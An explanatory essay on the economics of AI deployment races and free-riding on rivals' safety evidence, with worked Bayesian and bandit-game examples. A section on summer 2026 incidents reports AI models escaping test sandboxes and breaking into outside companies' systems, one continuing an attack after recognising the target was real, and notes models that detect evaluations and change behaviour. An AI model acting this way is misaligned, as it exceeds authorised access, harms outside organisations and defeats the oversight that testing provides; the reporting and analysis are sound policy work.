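# Does shared deployment information make competing AI developers too cautious or too reckless?

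## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Companies that build AI systems have to decide when a new one is safe enough to deploy, or release for real use. Economic theory gives conflicting accounts of how competition affects that decision. One body of work predicts that developers will hold back, each hoping that a rival will be the first to find out whether systems of that type are dangerous. Another predicts that they will release too early for fear of coming second. Each argument is sound on its own assumptions, so the main difficulty is working out which assumptions fit AI.

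Developers face the choice in practice. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this gain against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, has said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). A company that waits may therefore see a rival release a comparable system first.

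### Two developers with the same problem

In this example, two developers, A and B, have systems so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. Each developer puts the probability that the systems are unsafe, p, at 20%. Each can release this year or wait and decide next year, and the example ends after the second year. A safe release earns its developer $100 million a year. An unsafe one fails visibly within the year (a breakdown), and its developer withdraws it. Each breakdown costs A and B $700 million each, whoever caused it. The figures are illustrative, and the example leaves out discounting and testing to keep the arithmetic short.

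If A releases and B waits, B learns whether its own system is safe without releasing it. Economists call this evidence an information spillover, and they call it free-riding when B waits in order to get it. Oil companies also have a reason to wait, because they can learn about their own rock from a rival's well nearby. Hodgson (2019) found that weaker property rights in oil exploration make learning faster and more efficient but reduce the rate of exploration, and that a company has less incentive to free-ride when its own drilling licences are close together.

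A's failure can also hurt B. Customers may abandon the whole type of product, or a government may ban it, and B then loses money over a failure it did nothing to cause. That part of the cost is the shared harm, here $700 million.

The example so far leaves out any reward for going first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list several possible rewards, such as making it hard for users to switch and securing scarce hardware, data or researchers before competitors do. A first-mover advantage is the extra market share or power that an early company keeps if its system proves safe. The paper does not take this advantage for granted, because late entrants can free-ride on the leader's research and learn more about the market before committing. Some of the business research it cites finds that these benefits often outweigh the leader's.

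### Why deployment is an experiment

B's own tests can help settle the matter, but they leave a good deal open. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) assumes that only actual deployment fully reveals the risks, because people put general-purpose AI to an unusually broad range of uses and developers still understand little about how their models work inside. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supports this assumption. Its 2026 edition warns that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. A press release for the same edition, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from deployment and alter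 their behaviour accordingly.

So a release is partly a trial. If the system is unsafe, the developer finds out when the system harms users.

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a probability in light of such evidence. Suppose that 20 of 100 systems are unsafe, that half of the unsafe ones break down in their first year, and that safe ones never break down. After that year, 90 systems have a clean record, and 10 of those are unsafe. A developer who sees a clean year should lower its estimate of the probability that a system is unsafe from 20% to 10/90, or about 11%. A developer who sees a breakdown should raise it to 100%.

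A year without a failure is stronger evidence that a system is safe when unsafe systems fail more often. If 20 of 100 systems are unsafe and only one of those 20 fails in its first year, 19 of the 99 systems with a clean record are unsafe. A clean record then lowers the estimated chance that a system is unsafe only from 20% to 19.2%. A clean first year is therefore weak reassurance about rare and severe failures. In the two-developer example, every unsafe system fails within the year, so a single release settles the question of safety for both companies.

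### Cutoff beliefs and equilibrium

Suppose B waits. If A releases, it has an 80% chance of earning $100 million in each of two years and a 20% chance of losing $700 million. On average that comes to 80 + 80 − 140, a gain of $20 million. If A also waits, nobody learns anything, and an untested release next year would lose money on average (80 − 140), so both developers stay out and earn nothing. A therefore does better to release. For a general belief p, A releases as long as

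200(1 − p) − 700p > 0, which holds when p is below 22.2%.

That figure is A's cutoff belief, the highest probability that the system is unsafe at which A still deploys it.

B's sums are different once A has released. B can collect next year's profit anyway, because A's experience will tell it whether to enter. Releasing now adds only this year's profit, and it adds a second failure if the systems are unsafe. B joins in only if

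100(1 − p) − 700p > 0, which holds when p is below 12.5%.

The free evidence has cut B's cutoff belief by nearly half. At 20%, A releases and B waits.

This pair of choices is an equilibrium because neither developer can gain by changing its own choice while the other's stays the same. The reverse, in which B goes first, is also an equilibrium, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which one occurs. An equilibrium can be bad for a developer in it. B expects to earn $80 million from entering next year and to lose $140 million through A's possible failure, so A's release leaves B $60 million worse off than if neither had released. B still does best to wait, because releasing too would leave it even worse off.

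### Too cautious or too reckless compared with what?

Economists call the effects of A's decision on people who had no part in it externalities. The evidence B receives is an informational externality. The loss B may suffer is a payoff externality, as is any market share A takes by going first. Much of the theory of learning from others leaves out payoff externalities. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020), for example, players exert "a purely informational externality" on each other.

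Other effects fall on people outside the industry. Askell and her co-authors give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who bought the cars. They expect companies to invest too little in preventing such harms and in producing benefits for outsiders, since neither shows up fully in a company's accounts.

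For the two developers, let a safe release be worth $500 million a year to everyone else, and let each failure cost everyone else $500 million. The expected results over both years, in millions of dollars, are:

| Releases in the first year | A | B | Both developers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only (the equilibrium) | +20 | −60 | −40 | +1,100 | +1,060 |
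| A and B | −120 | −120 | −240 | +1,400 | +1,160 |

If one owner held both companies, it would look at the fourth column and release nothing. That is the joint-profit benchmark: what the developers would do if they maximized their combined profit. By this standard A is too reckless, because there is one release and there should be none. A planner who counted everyone's gains and losses would look at the last column and have both systems released at once. By this social benchmark the developers are too cautious, because there is one release and there should be two. (The planner could also hold both systems back and release them untested in the second year, but that would yield only $200 million.)

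So, on the same facts, a single release by A is excessive by one standard and insufficient by the other. Choi and colleagues define excessive and insufficient entry by comparing the number of first-period releases with the number that would maximize joint profit and, separately, with the number that would maximize social welfare. The claim that competition makes AI developers reckless has no definite meaning unless we specify the benchmark.

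Whether A's release benefits society also depends heavily on the size of the outside harm. If that harm rises from $500 million to $10 billion per failure, the total for A's release falls from a gain of $1,060 million to a loss of $840 million. The planner now wants no release either, so A is too reckless by both standards. A's own incentives haven't changed, because it bears none of the extra cost. The developers' combined profit is therefore a poor guide to what is safe enough when a failure could do great damage to the public.

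A developer can misjudge the total loss from a catastrophe even when it fully counts its own. Tan (2025) makes this point in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, about a two-player race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to perform all human cognitive tasks. Each player counts its own loss, D, but together they lose 2D. In the example, A counts $700 million, but the industry would lose $1,400 million. An owner of both companies would authorize the first release only if p were below 17.6%, while A goes ahead at any p up to 22.2%.

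### Two traditions

The theory of waiting goes back to *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999), which extends the classic problem of a gambler choosing between slot machines of unknown quality to many players who learn from one another's trials. Because information is then a public good, each player is tempted to leave the experimenting to others. The paper also finds an opposing "encouragement effect", in which a player may experiment more now so that others produce their evidence sooner. In the theory of racing, competitors sacrifice caution rather than evidence. Its best-known model for AI is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. In the model, N teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and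 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then avoids disaster with probability s. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(eN) whenever μ is smaller than eN, where e measures how much a team minds a rival's success (at e = 1, as much as a disaster). With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

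The two traditions make opposite predictions, and small changes to the example can reproduce either one. We get the waiting result if we remove the shared harm, so that each failure costs only the developer that caused it, and raise p to 25%. A release would now lose A $25 million on average, so neither developer goes first. But the evidence would be worth $75 million to the other developer, so the two together forgo a gain of $50 million and are too cautious by the joint-profit benchmark.

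The racing result arises under the original figures if a developer who goes first alone keeps 90% of the second year's combined sales. If A releases, B now expects to lose $124 million by waiting and $120 million by releasing too, so it releases. A faces the same figures and also releases. Each expects to lose $120 million, although both could have had zero by holding back. By the joint-profit benchmark this is a race to the bottom, because both developers deploy early when joint profit would be highest if neither did. By the social benchmark, the same race produces the best of the three results in the table when the outside harm is the original $500 million, and the worst when it is $10 billion.

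Neither founding paper could have produced both results. In Bolton and Harris's model, players affect one another only through what they learn. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the first AI ends the contest, so no team can learn from a rival's release. Askell and her co-authors discussed both first-mover advantage and free-riding in 2019, but without a formal model.

Formal work that joins the two lines of research for AI is recent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which competitors race to implement a risky technology but can learn more by waiting. Tan (2025) weighs the value of waiting against the fear of being overtaken when a catastrophe would strike every player. Choi and colleagues go furthest in treating the two predictions equally. In their model, rivalry can lead either to a race to the bottom or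 to too little early deployment, depending on how risky the technology is and how much a company gains by going first.

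## What one developer's release tells the others

In the two-developer example, A's release showed both companies within a year whether their systems were safe. Real releases are less informative because an unsafe system can run for a long time without failing, B's system is never an exact copy of A's, and B may never hear about A's failures.

### A record without failures

Suppose that an unsafe system fails at random, λ times a year on average, and that a safe one never fails. An unsafe system then has a chance of exp(−λt) of getting through t years without a failure. After t clean years, the probability that the system is unsafe is

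p·exp(−λt) / (1 − p + p·exp(−λt)).

The table applies this rule to a system that starts with a 20% probability of being unsafe.

| Average time between failures of an unsafe system | After 3 clean months | After 1 clean year | After 5 clean years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 months (λ = 2) | 13.2% | 3.3% | below 0.01% |
| 5 years (λ = 0.2) | 19.2% | 17.0% | 8.4% |
| 50 years (λ = 0.02) | 19.9% | 19.7% | 18.4% |

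A year without a disaster is weak evidence that a system is safe if disasters are rare. If an unsafe system causes one every 50 years on average, a clean year lowers the estimated probability that the system is unsafe by a third of a percentage point, and it would take about 40 clean years to lower it to 10%. The chance of a disaster is 0.40% in the first year and, if that year is clean, 0.39% in the second.

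The failure rate also depends on how widely a system is used. A system released to a few hundred testers has fewer chances to fail than one released to millions of people, so a year without failures among the testers is weaker evidence of safety.

Data on near-misses can speed up the learning. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) reports that October 2026 guidance from three US agencies defines a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. Suppose that, on average, an unsafe system causes a disaster every 50 years and has a near-miss every year, while a safe system has neither. A year without either event then lowers the estimated probability that a system is unsafe from 20% to 8.3%. A year without a disaster, with no data on near-misses, lowers it only to 19.7%.

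That improvement depends on rivals hearing about the near-misses. If they learn of one in ten, a year without bad news lowers their estimate only to 18.1%. A clean public record is therefore weak evidence when developers can keep their failures private.

### From a rival's system to one's own

B can learn about its own system from its own tests and from A's experience. Choi and colleagues give formulas for combining the two. In their model a test never condemns a safe system, but it catches an unsafe one only with probability β. The correlation of risks, ρ, runs from 0, where A's safety has no bearing on B's, to 1, where the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. After a clean test, the probability that B's system is unsafe is

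- p(1 − β) / (1 − βp) on the evidence of the test alone;
- p(1 − ρ)(1 − β) / [(1 − p) + ρp + p(1 − ρ)(1 − β)] if A's system has proved safe;
- [p + ρ(1 − p)](1 − β) / {(1 − p)(1 − ρ) + [p + ρ(1 − p)](1 − β)} if A's system has failed.

Suppose a developer's system has a prior probability p of 0.6 of being unsafe, and the correlation between its safety and that of a competitor's system is 0.8. The developer's test catches half of unsafe systems and never flags safe ones. If the system passes, the probability that it is unsafe falls to 0.43. If the competitor has already released its system, that probability is 0.06 when the release proved safe and 0.85 when it proved unsafe.

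Counting 1,000 pairs of systems makes it easier to see why. Both systems are unsafe in 552 pairs and both are safe in 352. Only A's is unsafe in 48 pairs, and only B's in another 48. A's system proves safe in 400 pairs. B's is unsafe in 48 of those, and the test catches 24, so 24 of the 376 B systems that pass are unsafe, or 6%. A's system proves unsafe in the other 600 pairs. B's is unsafe in 552 of those, and the test misses half, so 276 of the 324 B systems that pass are unsafe, or 85%.

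A's failure outweighs B's clean test here, and B ends up more worried than it was before it tested anything. The test would outweigh the failure only if β were greater than ρ / [p + ρ(1 − p)], which means catching more than 87% of unsafe systems. Much depends on the correlation, as the same example shows with other values of ρ:

| Correlation of risks (ρ) | B's estimate if A's system proves safe | B's estimate if A's system fails |
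|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Waiting for A's result makes sense only if the result could change B's decision. Suppose B would lose as much from a failure as it would gain from a success, so its cutoff belief is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, B deploys if A's system proves safe and holds back if it fails. At a correlation of 0.1, A's failure raises B's estimate of its own chance of failure only to 0.47. B would then deploy after its own clean test whatever happened to A, so it would gain nothing from free-riding on A's release.

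The formulas treat A's result as conclusive, which makes a rival's success look more reassuring than it usually is. If unsafe systems fail once every six months on average, a year without a failure at A lowers B's estimate from 0.43 to 0.15, rather than to the 0.06 the formulas give. If they fail once every 50 years on average, the same year lowers it only to 0.42.

### The disclosures of summer 2026

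On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days earlier. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls it the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public.

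Anthropic responded by reviewing its own records, as described in its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. These six runs belonged to three separate incidents. Anthropic published the findings on July 30 and urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

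Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anyone who checked 10,000 of those runs at random would have had a 64% chance of missing all six. The earliest incident was in April, and neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. Before the review, then, even Anthropic would have wrongly reported a clean record.

All three incidents involved Irregular, a contractor that runs security tests for AI developers. Its test environment was supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration connected it to the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, OpenAI reported two more cases on August 4, one at Irregular and one at the UK's AI Security Institute. A day later Meta said that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test by Irregular. Fortune (2026) reports that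 Meta confirmed the incident after the news site The Information revealed it. The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* says that Irregular traced Meta's case to the same problem as Anthropic's and began drafting guidance on secure testing.

OpenAI's disclosure clearly led Anthropic to look for similar failures. Anthropic also promised changes, including continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on its contractors. The link to Meta is less certain, because the timing suggests but doesn't prove that Anthropic's findings led Irregular to check its other clients' tests.

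Other developers' silence was poor evidence that they had had no containment failures. In late July, KQED reported in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, and warned that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others might have had similar ones without revealing them. A failure at Meta became public within two weeks.

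Most of these failures arose in testing, not in public deployment. They don't fit the standard model well, because it assumes that test results stay private and that rivals learn nothing until a developer releases its system. Here the tests themselves harmed outsiders, and rivals learned from them without a release. A developer that delays a release can therefore still cause harm and produce evidence for others while it tests. That evidence is narrower than evidence from a public release, because OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous requests.

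### Why risks go together and evidence goes stale

Choi and colleagues attribute the correlation between developers' risks to homogenization. Developers use increasingly similar methods, and many products adapt the same few large general-purpose models, known as foundation models. A flaw in one of those models, or in the data behind it, can then appear in every product that depends on it. Shared contractors are another source of correlation. In the summer's incidents, misconfigured tests at the contractor Irregular affected models from three developers.

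A single correlation figure hides differences between causes. The fault at Irregular could have exposed any client's model, however well the client had designed it. But OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). That is a warning for any developer with equally capable models and similar weaknesses in its test environment. Several reports can also share one cause. Three companies' reports of trouble at the same contractor are closer to one piece of evidence about that contractor than to three independent pieces of evidence about AI models.

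A rival needs to know why a system failed before it can tell whether its own systems have the same problem, but the first public accounts often leave out the cause. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first account left unanswered, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had, and how much their safeguards differed from those of public products.

Companies also have an interest in how others interpret their failures. Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which means making a model's aims match its developer's. This is partly fair, because the models had wrongly been told in the test instructions that they had no internet access. But in the incident with the most serious impact, the model continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real.

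That model, Opus 4.7, was the oldest of the three. The newer Mythos 5 recognized signs that it was on the real internet but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Still, if behaviour can change this much from one generation to the next, evidence about an old model soon loses value.

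The earlier formulas give a rough idea of how fast old evidence loses value. Suppose that each generation has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, and that older generations matter only through the ones in between. The correlation across three generations is then 0.8³, or about 0.51. In the example with a prior of 0.6, if a rival's system from three generations ago proved safe and B's own test was clean, the chance that B's new system is unsafe is 17%, compared with 6% when the correlation was 0.8. If the rival's system failed instead, the chance is 67%, compared with 85%.

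A change of safeguards or users can have the same effect. Anthropic says the protections on its public products would have blocked what its models did in the tests. If so, the incidents are better evidence about the underlying models than about the products, and matter most to a rival with weaker protections. Likewise, a good record among a few vetted business customers is limited evidence about a release to the general public, because the public will use the system in more varied ways and sometimes maliciously.

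### Which reports reach rivals

A released model is the most accessible source of information about a developer's work, because rivals can usually try it like any other customer. OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a more formal arrangement, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*. Each would test the other's commercial models for safety problems and agree not to keep the data. The tests would give each company evidence about the other's released models, but not about those still in development.

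Developers also publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. California's AI safety law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish a similar transparency report by the time they release a new model, according to a California Legislature analysis. The report must describe the developer's risk assessments, whether outsiders took part in them, and whether the model reached any of the developer's risk thresholds. Rivals can therefore see some test results that are private in Choi and colleagues' model, although the developer still decides how to run most of the tests.

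Outside evaluators can provide a more independent account, within limits that the developer sets. OpenAI allowed two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period ending on July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation, and fixes had worked. Other developers could therefore learn a lot about how the agents had behaved, but less about which precautions had failed, which they would need to know to fix their own.

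A permanent industry body could pass on such details. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a joint standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That launch date is too late for the body to have helped with the summer's incidents.

Rivals also have to believe what a developer discloses. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* studies two competing labs that each have private evidence of danger and can choose whether to share it. A lab may suspect that its rival is exaggerating a risk to slow it down, so selective disclosure can undermine trust even when the danger is real. A warning is most credible when the lab receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. Anthropic was in roughly that position in July, since it could search its own test records for the kind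 of failure OpenAI had described. OpenAI was also admitting its own failure, which gives a rival less reason to suspect a trick.

Reports to regulators are much less likely to reach other developers. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, the report form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. The state may share them with its legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but rival developers are not on that list.

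The Hugging Face attack did not trigger even this limited duty. Three of the law's four types of reportable incident require actual harm, such as physical injury, according to Arnold and Llerena. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They thought it was unclear whether the attack met that description. A state official told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

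The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property as well as to people (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face attack. But the EU does not require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

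In the United States, federal agencies have also begun to collect more information. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security testing before deploying them. A week later, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the department had removed the details from its website. In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and the federal guidance on near-misses set up channels for reporting them to three agencies. Officials learn more about what is going wrong through these arrangements, but rival developers benefit only if officials pass the information on.

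GovAI recommends that governments require near-miss reports, including on failures during training, testing and internal use, and ensure that the whole industry receives the lessons. But Hoefer observes that a candid report may also help someone sue or prosecute the company. Developers therefore have a reason to leave out the details that would be most useful to others. GovAI suggests trying out safe-harbour arrangements to encourage early and candid reporting.

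California will produce its first summary of reported incidents in January 2027, but the law requires the state to anonymize and aggregate the information. A rival could learn from the summary that failures are happening, but probably not whether its own systems are vulnerable to them.

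## Why developers wait when only information is shared

Better disclosure alone would not make developers release sooner. Even if each company could see everything its rivals did, it might still prefer to let one of them go first. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies this problem for any new technology whose failure rate is unknown. In its example, Airbus went back to older nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787. Airbus could learn from those incidents without having any fires of its own.

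In the simplest version of the model, N developers have systems that are either all safe or all unsafe. A safe system never fails, and an unsafe one fails λ times a year on average. Each failure costs h, borne entirely by the developer whose system failed. A developer that holds back its system loses s a year, which for an AI company would be the profit it gives up. Developers immediately see one another's deployments and failures, so they all have the same estimate, p, of the probability that the systems are unsafe.

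The first failure proves that all the systems are unsafe, and every developer then withdraws for good. Until then, p slowly falls. A developer can also deploy partially, for instance to only some of its customers, which reduces its risk and the evidence it produces in the same proportion.

The example in this section uses a discount rate of r = 0.1 and sets s = 1. An unsafe system fails at a rate of λ = 0.2, or once every five years on average. A failure costs h = 40, which is $4 billion if s stands for $100 million a year. These figures are illustrative and don't come from data on AI companies.

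### How much risk is worth taking to learn

A short-sighted developer looks only at current costs. Deploying costs it λhp a year on average, or $800 million times p, and holding back costs it $100 million. It therefore deploys only if p is no higher than

s / (λh) = 0.125.

A lone developer that looks ahead will accept more risk, because it can withdraw after a failure and keep earning if none occurs. Holding back forever costs it $1 billion, once it discounts future losses to their value today. If it deploys and the system is unsafe, it eventually loses $4 billion from the failure and another $1 billion from having to stay out afterwards. That loss lies some years ahead, so discounting cuts it by a third, to $3.33 billion. Deploying therefore costs $3.33 billion times p on average, which is less than $1 billion as long as p is below

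(r + λ)s / [λ(rh + s)] = 0.30.

At 25%, for example, this developer accepts an expected loss of $200 million a year from failures to avoid giving up $100 million of profit. It takes on the extra $100 million loss to find out whether it has a safe system.

Two developers acting jointly would go further. If both deploy, the first failure of an unsafe system comes twice as quickly on average, but the pair pays for only one failure, because the other developer withdraws in time. Each one's share of the loss is $2 billion, plus the $1 billion cost of staying out. Discounting reduces this to $2.4 billion, so the average cost of deploying is below $1 billion for each developer as long as p is below

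(r + Nλ)s / [λ(rh + Ns)] = 0.417.

The cutoff belief under the joint-profit benchmark is 30%. At any p between 30% and 41.7%, a developer on its own would refuse to deploy, even though both developers would gain if both deployed. This benchmark excludes harm to the public.

### What happens when they compete

Suppose that p is 25% and both developers are fully deployed, as their joint interest requires. If B holds back for a short time, it saves $200 million a year in expected failures and gives up $100 million a year in profit, a net saving of $100 million a year. But holding back also slows learning, and the lost evidence was worth $70 million a year to each developer. B ignores A's loss, so it gains $30 million a year by holding back, although the two together lose $40 million a year.

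The lower the risk, the less B saves by waiting. Its saving equals the value to B of its own evidence when p is

(r + Nλ)s / [λ(rh + s + (N − 1)λh)] = 0.192.

If p is no higher than 19.2%, both developers deploy fully in equilibrium, as they would if they acted jointly. If p is higher, each would rather hold back at least partly while the other deploys fully.

Some deployment continues above 19.2%, however. If A stopped completely at 25%, for example, B would have nobody to learn from and would be willing to deploy by itself. Keller and Rady show that there is only one equilibrium in which both developers follow the same rule (a symmetric equilibrium). Between 19.2% and about 35.4%, each deploys just enough to leave the other indifferent between deploying and waiting. Above 35.4%, neither deploys.

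The upper limit comes from the expected cost to each developer in the range where deployment is partial. Expressed as an amount per year, that cost is

W(p) = rh + s − rs/λ + (rs/λ)(1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/p] + C(1 − p).

The constant C is about −5.72 here, which makes W equal to the cost under full deployment at p = 0.192. Each developer deploys a fraction (s − W(p)) / [(N − 1)(λhp − s)] of its capacity. That fraction falls to zero when W reaches s, because deploying is then no better than staying out. The table compares the result with the two cases without competition.

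| Probability that the systems are unsafe | Deployed by one developer alone | Deployed by each of two competitors | Deployed by each of two acting jointly |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 38% | 100% |
| 28% | 100% | 22% | 100% |
| 32% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Free-riding accounts for the gap between the last two columns. Between 19.2% and 41.7%, the competitors deploy less than would maximize their joint profit, so they are too cautious by that benchmark. At 28%, they deploy a total of 44% of one developer's capacity, less than the 100% that one developer would deploy alone.

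Competition can therefore slow learning. If no failure occurs, two developers acting jointly need about a year and a half to bring p down from 30% to 19.2%. One developer deploying fully by itself needs about three years, and two competitors need about four. Each competitor is still better off than it would be alone, because it has to produce less of the evidence itself.

In the row for 32%, a lone developer would not deploy at all, but each competitor deploys 8% of its capacity. In this model, that is still too little by the joint-profit benchmark, although an observer might conclude that competition had made the companies reckless.

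Free-riding gets worse with more developers. With five, the joint cutoff rises to 61.1%, because all five learn from a single failure and split the loss. But full deployment stops at 14.9%, close to the short-sighted developer's 12.5%. Some deployment continues up to 37.8%, slightly further than with two developers.

### Why a clean record encourages others

A developer is willing to deploy at 32% because good results would lead its rival to deploy sooner, which is Bolton and Harris's encouragement effect.

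Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, explain the waiting by asking how a player should respond to rivals who behave as if they were alone. In the example, suppose A deploys whenever p is 30% or lower, and p is now 31%. A will wait, and p will stay at 31%, unless B deploys. If B deploys for about three months without a failure, p will fall to 30% and A will deploy too.

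Those three months carry a 1.4% chance of a failure, for an expected loss of $57 million, but B also earns about $24 million of profit it would otherwise give up. Once A has entered, B can hold back and learn from A's record, which lowers B's expected costs by about $350 million. B should therefore deploy when the risk is 31%. Lowering the risk to 29% makes B less willing to deploy. At that level, A is already deploying and needs no encouragement, so B should wait.

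A would not follow such a fixed rule, since it has the same reasons to wait as B. In the symmetric equilibrium, both developers respond to each other, which produces the gradual decline in the table. But some deployment still occurs above 30%, which is the main feature of the example.

This encouragement effect survives even when a single failure settles the question. That may seem odd, because after a failure nobody has anything left to learn and nobody deploys, so a failure can't encourage anyone. The effect is absent from an earlier model by Keller, Rady and Martin Cripps, in which a single success settles the question. A developer in that model can't get useful evidence from its rivals by deploying at a risk it would refuse alone. If it succeeds, it knows that the technology is good and needs no more evidence. If nothing happens, everyone becomes more pessimistic and the rivals stay out.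 Deployment therefore stops at the lone developer's cutoff, however many developers there are.

When the decisive event is a failure, a year without one is evidence that the systems are safe, but not proof. Suppose p is 32% and one developer deploys fully for a year. There is a 94% chance that nothing goes wrong, in which case p falls to 27.8%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each developer then deploys 23% of its capacity, compared with 8% when p was 32%. Because the systems could still be unsafe, the first developer benefits from the evidence its rival adds. Keller and Rady also find this encouragement effect when safe systems occasionally fail, so that one failure is not conclusive.

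The encouragement effect depends on impatience. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, Keller and Rady find free-riding but no encouragement effect, because the players don't discount the future. The players also receive some background evidence without experimenting, and they eventually learn the truth whatever they do. They don't mind when they learn it, so they gain nothing from getting evidence sooner. A company that needs revenue soon is more likely to value earlier evidence.

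### When more information makes both worse off

Shared information can even harm both competitors in this model. At p = 25%, each developer's expected cost in the symmetric equilibrium is $624 million. If a free public test were equally likely to move the estimate to 20% or 30%, each developer's expected cost would be $480 million at 20% and $794 million at 30%. The average is $637 million, which is $13 million more than without the test.

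A test helps each developer make its own decision, but it also changes how much evidence the other one produces. Keller and Rady show that the second effect can outweigh the first when the news is minor and the developers are deploying only partially. A test that fully revealed whether the systems were safe would cut each developer's expected cost to $250 million, so both would welcome it. A policy of sharing test results could therefore disappoint if the results moved estimates only slightly, although this model leaves out any protection the tests gave the public.

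### Whether developers could avoid free-riding

Instead of following the symmetric equilibrium, one developer could deploy while the other waits, and they could swap roles as p falls. In the example, this turn-taking keeps one system in full use at any p between 19.2% and about 39.7%, almost up to the joint cutoff. It lowers the average expected cost from $794 million to $768 million when p is 30%, but raises it slightly, from $624 million to $635 million, when p is 25%.

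The developer that waits first can end up worse off than the one that deploys first, even though the first to deploy does so when the risk is higher. Suppose A deploys while the risk is high and B is due to take over once it has fallen. Keller and Rady show that A's early record may be worth nothing to B, because a good record only brings forward B's own turn to take the risk.

Both arrangements assume that each developer's choice depends only on the current estimate of risk, not on what the other did earlier. Economists call this a Markov strategy. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019) argue in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* that this assumption is the main source of the free-riding result. If developers can respond to past behaviour, each can threaten to stop deploying when the other shirks.

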